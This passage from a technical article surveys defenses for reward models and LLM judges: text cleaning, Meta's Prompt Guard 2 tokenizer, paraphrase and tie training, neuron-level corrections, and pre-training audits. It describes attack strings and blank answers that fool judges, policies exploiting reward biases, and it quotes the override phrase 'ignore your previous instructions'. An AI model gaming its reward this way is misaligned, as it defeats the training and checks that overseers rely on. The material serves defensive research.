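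Even a perfect version of this defense wouldn't teach a model to treat three spaces like one. It teaches the model that one token of three spaces is equivalent to three tokens of one space, because both decode to the same string, but three spaces and one space are different strings. A reward model that receives text always gets the canonical tokenization anyway, so the training could help mainly with homoglyphs and zero-width characters, which break words into unfamiliar pieces.

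Byte-level models such as ByT5, which did well in TokSuite, have a similar limitation, because the network still receives every extra space as an extra byte. They also process longer sequences. "Hello, how are you?" is 19 bytes but only six GPT-2 tokens, so a byte-level reward model would have about three times as many positions to process.

### Meta's modified tokenizer

Meta has released Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with a tokenizer designed to withstand altered text. The classifier checks a language model's input for attempts to override the model's instructions. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page describes it as a BERT model that labels a string "benign" or "malicious".

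According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the model's modified tokenizer resists "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". An attacker might use either to disguise a familiar phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions". If the tokenizer undoes the disguise, the classifier receives the phrase it learned to recognize. The card doesn't explain how the tokenizer works.

At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger model in the new version catches 97.5% of attacks, up from 21.2% for the old version. Meta attributes this gain to a new loss function and doesn't report the tokenizer's effect separately. Meta also warns that attackers may still find ways around the classifier.

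A tokenizer that ignores inserted whitespace suits this classifier, which only has to recognize attacks, because whitespace rarely determines whether a prompt is an attack. A reward model for code or formatted answers needs some of that whitespace to judge quality. Changing the tokenizer of a trained reward model is also riskier than cleaning its input, because the model learned to score the old tokens and might respond unpredictably to new ones. Neither Meta's figures nor the experiments by Steger and colleagues and by Mady and colleagues involved a reward model, so the size of these benefits and drawbacks in reward training is still uncertain.

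## Retraining and auditing the reward model

Cleaning the text removes odd spaces and characters, but a judge can still mark the word "Solution" as a correct answer. Li and colleagues standardized the whitespace in their attack strings and removed special tokens. At least one string still fooled Qwen3-30B on 97% of questions, compared with 96% without the cleaning. Fixing a weakness like this requires changing the judge itself.

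### Similar scores for an answer and its paraphrase

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They used rated answers instead of preference pairs, and minimized

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where x is the question, y the answer, s its rating and y′ a paraphrase from Llama 3 70B. The second term is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two scores, and α, which they set to 10, controls its weight. The first term is necessary because a model that gave every answer the same score would have no penalty at all.

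They compared this model with one trained the standard way on the same ratings. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after the changes in *reWordBench*, with the standard model's figure first in each cell.

| Subset | Original text | Altered text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
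| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop on Chat shrank by 7.4 points, but 3.1 of those came from lower accuracy on the original text. On Safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered text, so its smaller drop isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had no explicit safety examples.

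It is unclear whether paraphrase training helps with homoglyphs or spaces. Wu and colleagues report the new model's results for paraphrases and for all other changes combined, but not for each change separately. The combined drop on Chat shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points, which could include a large gain on homoglyphs or none. Spaces around punctuation had lowered the scores of the ten models in their main test by only one or two points, so there was little room for improvement on spaces.

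The linear model used earlier, r = w · content + v · spacing, gives a reason to doubt that training on paraphrases would make the reward model less sensitive to spacing. A language model's paraphrase almost always has normal spacing, as the original does, so the penalty gives v no gradient. If y′ is instead a triple-spaced copy of y, the content terms cancel and the penalty becomes α · v². With v = 1.27 and α = 10, this is about 16, and training would push v towards zero. The penalty on paraphrases did help with changes very unlike a paraphrase, so it might also help with spacing. But developers can make triple-spaced copies with a few lines of code, so they don't need to rely on paraphrases for this.

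The paraphrase penalty also improved answer selection. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and used the one the reward model scored highest. Answers chosen with the model trained with the penalty beat those chosen with the standard model in up to 59% of cases, as judged by Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases.

### Ties, and failures that the reward model helps to find

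Developers can also use ties to teach a preference reward model to ignore a feature. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) put two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. This trains the model to score the answers equally, giving each a 50% probability of being preferred. They add pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, so that the reward model still responds to content. Training on both kinds of pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

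These pairs don't deliberately include odd spacing, but a normal answer and its triple-spaced copy would also make a suitable tie. Developers could instead label the normal version as the winner, because triple spaces make prose harder to read. But the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows, so long training could make the model penalize odd spacing too heavily.

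Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to find its own mistakes. A language model writes new versions of an answer, using the reward model's scores to guide its choice of words. The aim is to find versions that are still good by the standard of the original data but score low, or still bad but score high. Fine-tuning the reward model on a small number of these improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average across two datasets about helpful and harmless answers.

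The preprint *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports adding 5% more data, but its training-set sizes imply about 10%. One dataset grew from 42,537 examples to 46,790. An older method that mixes answers from within the dataset needed 340,296 examples.

This search would probably miss triple spaces, because a language model rarely writes them, even when a reward model guides its choice of words. Developers could start the search from answers that already contain odd spacing.

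### Judges that learn to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge to reject answers that contain no solution. They sampled 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM, a judge that already rejected most blank answers. GPT-4o mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which typically describes what the solution will do. They labeled these sentences NO, added them to the 160,000 examples, and trained two judges called Master-RM.

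None of the ten nearly empty test answers appeared in the added data. On the multi-subject benchmark, neither Master-RM model accepted any of them more than 0.2% of the time. False positive rates were higher on NaturalReasoning (see the next table).

| Answer | Multi-sub RM (7B) | Master-RM 7B | Master-RM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Period | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
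| Comma | 1.9% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Colon | 11.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM started from the same language model, so the difference between them is probably due to the 20,000 added sentences. The effect of training on opening sentences carried over to blanks and punctuation, though the training included neither. It also didn't make the judge reject too many answers, since the smaller Master-RM's verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90.

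Li and colleagues tried newer attack strings from their automated search on Master-RM. At least one string still succeeded on 9.6% of MATH questions and 2.3% of AIME questions, but none succeeded when appended to a wrong solution.

Li and colleagues used their attack strings to retrain Qwen3-30B as a judge. Half of the 10,000 training examples were correct answers in untidy formats, labeled YES. The other half, labeled NO, included bare strings, strings inside plausible solutions and ordinary wrong answers. The researchers then repeated their reinforcement learning runs with the retrained judge.

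| Result | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong approvals per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Median wrong approvals per run, MATH | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 wrong approvals, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct share of approved responses, MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Correct share of all responses, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs that ended with very short responses, MATH | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
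| Mean wrong approvals per run, GSM8K | 665 | 27 |

After retraining, approvals of empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets. But about one in eight approved responses on MATH was still wrong, and in two runs the policy's average response still shrank to under 30 words. A new search also produced 3,954 strings that the training had not covered, and the retrained judge wrongly approved these about 10% of the time.

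More training strings didn't always help. Training the Llama-based Omni-Judge on ten strings covering nine kinds of attack lowered the false positive rate on unfamiliar strings from 30.4% to 4.0%. With 50 strings the rate rose to 99.9%, and 41 of the extra ones came from two kinds of attack. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, someone who retrains a reward model on altered text should probably balance spaces, invisible characters and homoglyphs instead of adding thousands of examples of whichever is easiest to generate.

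### Corrections inside a finished model

Developers can also change how a finished reward model computes its score, without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, describes a method that works on individual neurons, the units inside the network:

1. The researchers count five surface features in 500 benchmark examples. These are length, exclamation marks, bold text, words shared with the question, and double newlines, which separate paragraphs.
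2. They record every neuron's activity at the last token and calculate how strongly it correlates with each count.
3. They select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations.
4. Whenever the model scores a new answer, they replace the activity of these neurons with its median value.

Two answers then have identical values in the selected neurons, so a difference in paragraph breaks can affect the score only through the rest of the network.

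The results for newlines were mixed. Correcting for them lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer has fewer paragraph breaks, from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM, a model with two billion parameters, and from 75.6% to 74.9% for the larger FsfairX. If the reward models had overvalued paragraph breaks, the correction should have raised accuracy on these pairs.

The effect on a trained policy was more encouraging, at least with GRM. The researchers had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to many questions, then trained Gemma 2 on those choices. Before this training, Gemma 2 averaged 7.80 double newlines per answer. Training with the ordinary GRM raised this to 8.62, but training with the corrected version raised it only to 7.85. For FsfairX, the correction made almost no difference (7.85 without it, 7.90 with it).

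The method needs a list of features to correct, and some of those features vary too little in ordinary answers. For example, if no answer contains triple spaces, there is no correlation with triple spacing to correct. Developers would have to add altered copies to the 500 examples.

*One Bias After Another* uses pairs from the start. To correct a bias towards or against length, for example, the researchers take short correct answers and longer versions of them. They average the reward model's last-token vectors for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p, called a probe. They then remove that direction from the vector h of every new answer:

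h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. For an older reward model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the uncertainty correction. The method couldn't fix the reward models' tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, because removing the direction associated with this bias also made them worse at recognizing when the user was right. The researchers also considered the bias toward the writing style of particular language models too complex for the method.

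They did not try the method on spacing, where differences between topics would cause a problem. If the score is w · h, the correction subtracts (w · p)(p · h). Because w · p is the same for every topic, a single direction p can explain a bonus in political answers and a penalty in emails only if triple spaces move h in opposite directions along p for the two topics. Averaging over both topics would then largely cancel the difference that the probe is meant to capture. A separate probe for each group of topics might work, but the software would have to identify the topic before scoring.

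### Pressure that moves to another bias

Correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their example, from May 2026, is the experiment with a length penalty on the Skywork model's score. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with the reward

reward = Skywork score − λ · (number of tokens / 100),

using four random seeds for each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

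| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

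With λ at 8, each token lowers the score by 0.08, so a ten-token phrase that expresses doubt lowers it by 0.8. If a cautious answer and a shorter, confident one had equal scores before the correction, the confident one now scores higher, even though the reward model still scores confidence the same way. This could plausibly explain the rise in confidence, but that rise was small compared with the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have given the policy less room to work out the facts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a harmful side effect than of this mechanism.

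The neuron study provides some independent evidence. It compared its method with two length corrections. Gemma 2 used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the ordinary GRM, and 0.66 and 0.62 with these corrections. With FsfairX, neither correction increased the number of exclamation marks.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof compares four cases that differ only in the starting policy, with the same reward model, correction and test answers. The test results are identical in all four, but after training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves while picking up a new bias, and two get worse. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

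*One Bias After Another* shares three authors with this paper and addresses part of the concern. It tests the length probe on answers that the corrected reward models chose from 64 candidates, not only on a fixed benchmark. Answer quality on general instructions improved for four of the five models, and average accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The test doesn't show whether the chosen answers became more confident or more flattering.

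Spacing may be less prone to substitution than length, because hardly any ordinary answers have triple spaces. Cleaning the text is safer in this respect than retraining, which can change the score of every answer. Cleaning doesn't change the scores of answers that are already clean, so their ranking against each other stays the same.

### An audit before training

A team can find many of these problems before it trains a policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs. The team runs its verifier and a stricter one on the same altered answers, then inspects every answer that only its own verifier accepts. After fixing the cause, it repeats the test with new alterations.

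Ray mostly tested verifiers with deliberate bugs, but also found a mismatch in math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by the study's rules. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the test answers, while math-verify could parse 90%. A third checker, for tool calls, accepted no wrong answers because it couldn't parse any of the 80 it received. An audit should therefore report how many answers the scorer could parse and how many correct ones it rejected, as well as its false positive rate.

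A team could run the following tests for spacing and Unicode effects, with the chat template and the code for reading verdicts that it will use in training.

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided edits | Alter one copy of an answer and compare it with the original | The altered copy scores higher in any topic |
| Two-sided edits | Alter both answers in a preference pair | The reward model ranks more pairs wrongly |
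| Blank answers | Submit an empty string, spaces, line breaks, punctuation and stock openers | A judge accepts them, or a reward model scores them near normal answers |
| Selection | Sample many answers per question and keep the highest-scoring one | A held-out judge disagrees with the choices more often as the number of samples grows |

A script should make the edits, including two spaces after a full stop, triple spaces, extra line breaks, narrow no-break spaces, zero-width characters and single homoglyphs. For mathematics and code, the script should leave out edits that change the meaning, such as new indentation in Python.

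The one-sided test needs many answers per topic. Wang and colleagues' sample of 240 gave an interval of ±0.31 for one of the political topics, so an interval of ±0.1 would require about 2,300 answers. That precision can matter because, when β is 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the altered version by about seven under the optimal-policy formula.

How often a judge can safely accept blank answers depends on how often the policy answers correctly. The larger Master-RM accepts 3.9% of blanks on NaturalReasoning, so a policy that solves only 2% of the questions would still get more reward by submitting blanks. If a judge accepts none of 300 blanks, its true acceptance rate is probably below 1%, but that might still be too high for very hard questions.

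The held-out judge should come from a different model family, and the team shouldn't use it to train or choose the scorer. It should also pass the blank-answer test. Giving it cleaned text prevents odd spacing from influencing its verdict, and a program can count the unusual characters separately.

Selection is the easiest way to look for substitution before a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different families and measuring length, confidence and flattery before and after each correction. But selection can only find exploits that already appear in the policy's answers. If the policy triple-spaces one answer in a million, 64 samples for each of 500 questions have only about a 3% chance of including one. The one-sided edits test for that exploit directly.

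A team that retrains the reward model because of these results should keep some kinds of edits out of the new training data and use them for testing. For example, it could train on triple spaces, then test with four spaces and no-break spaces. If only the triple-space gap closes, the model has learned to ignore just that pattern and will need either more varied training or text cleaning as well.
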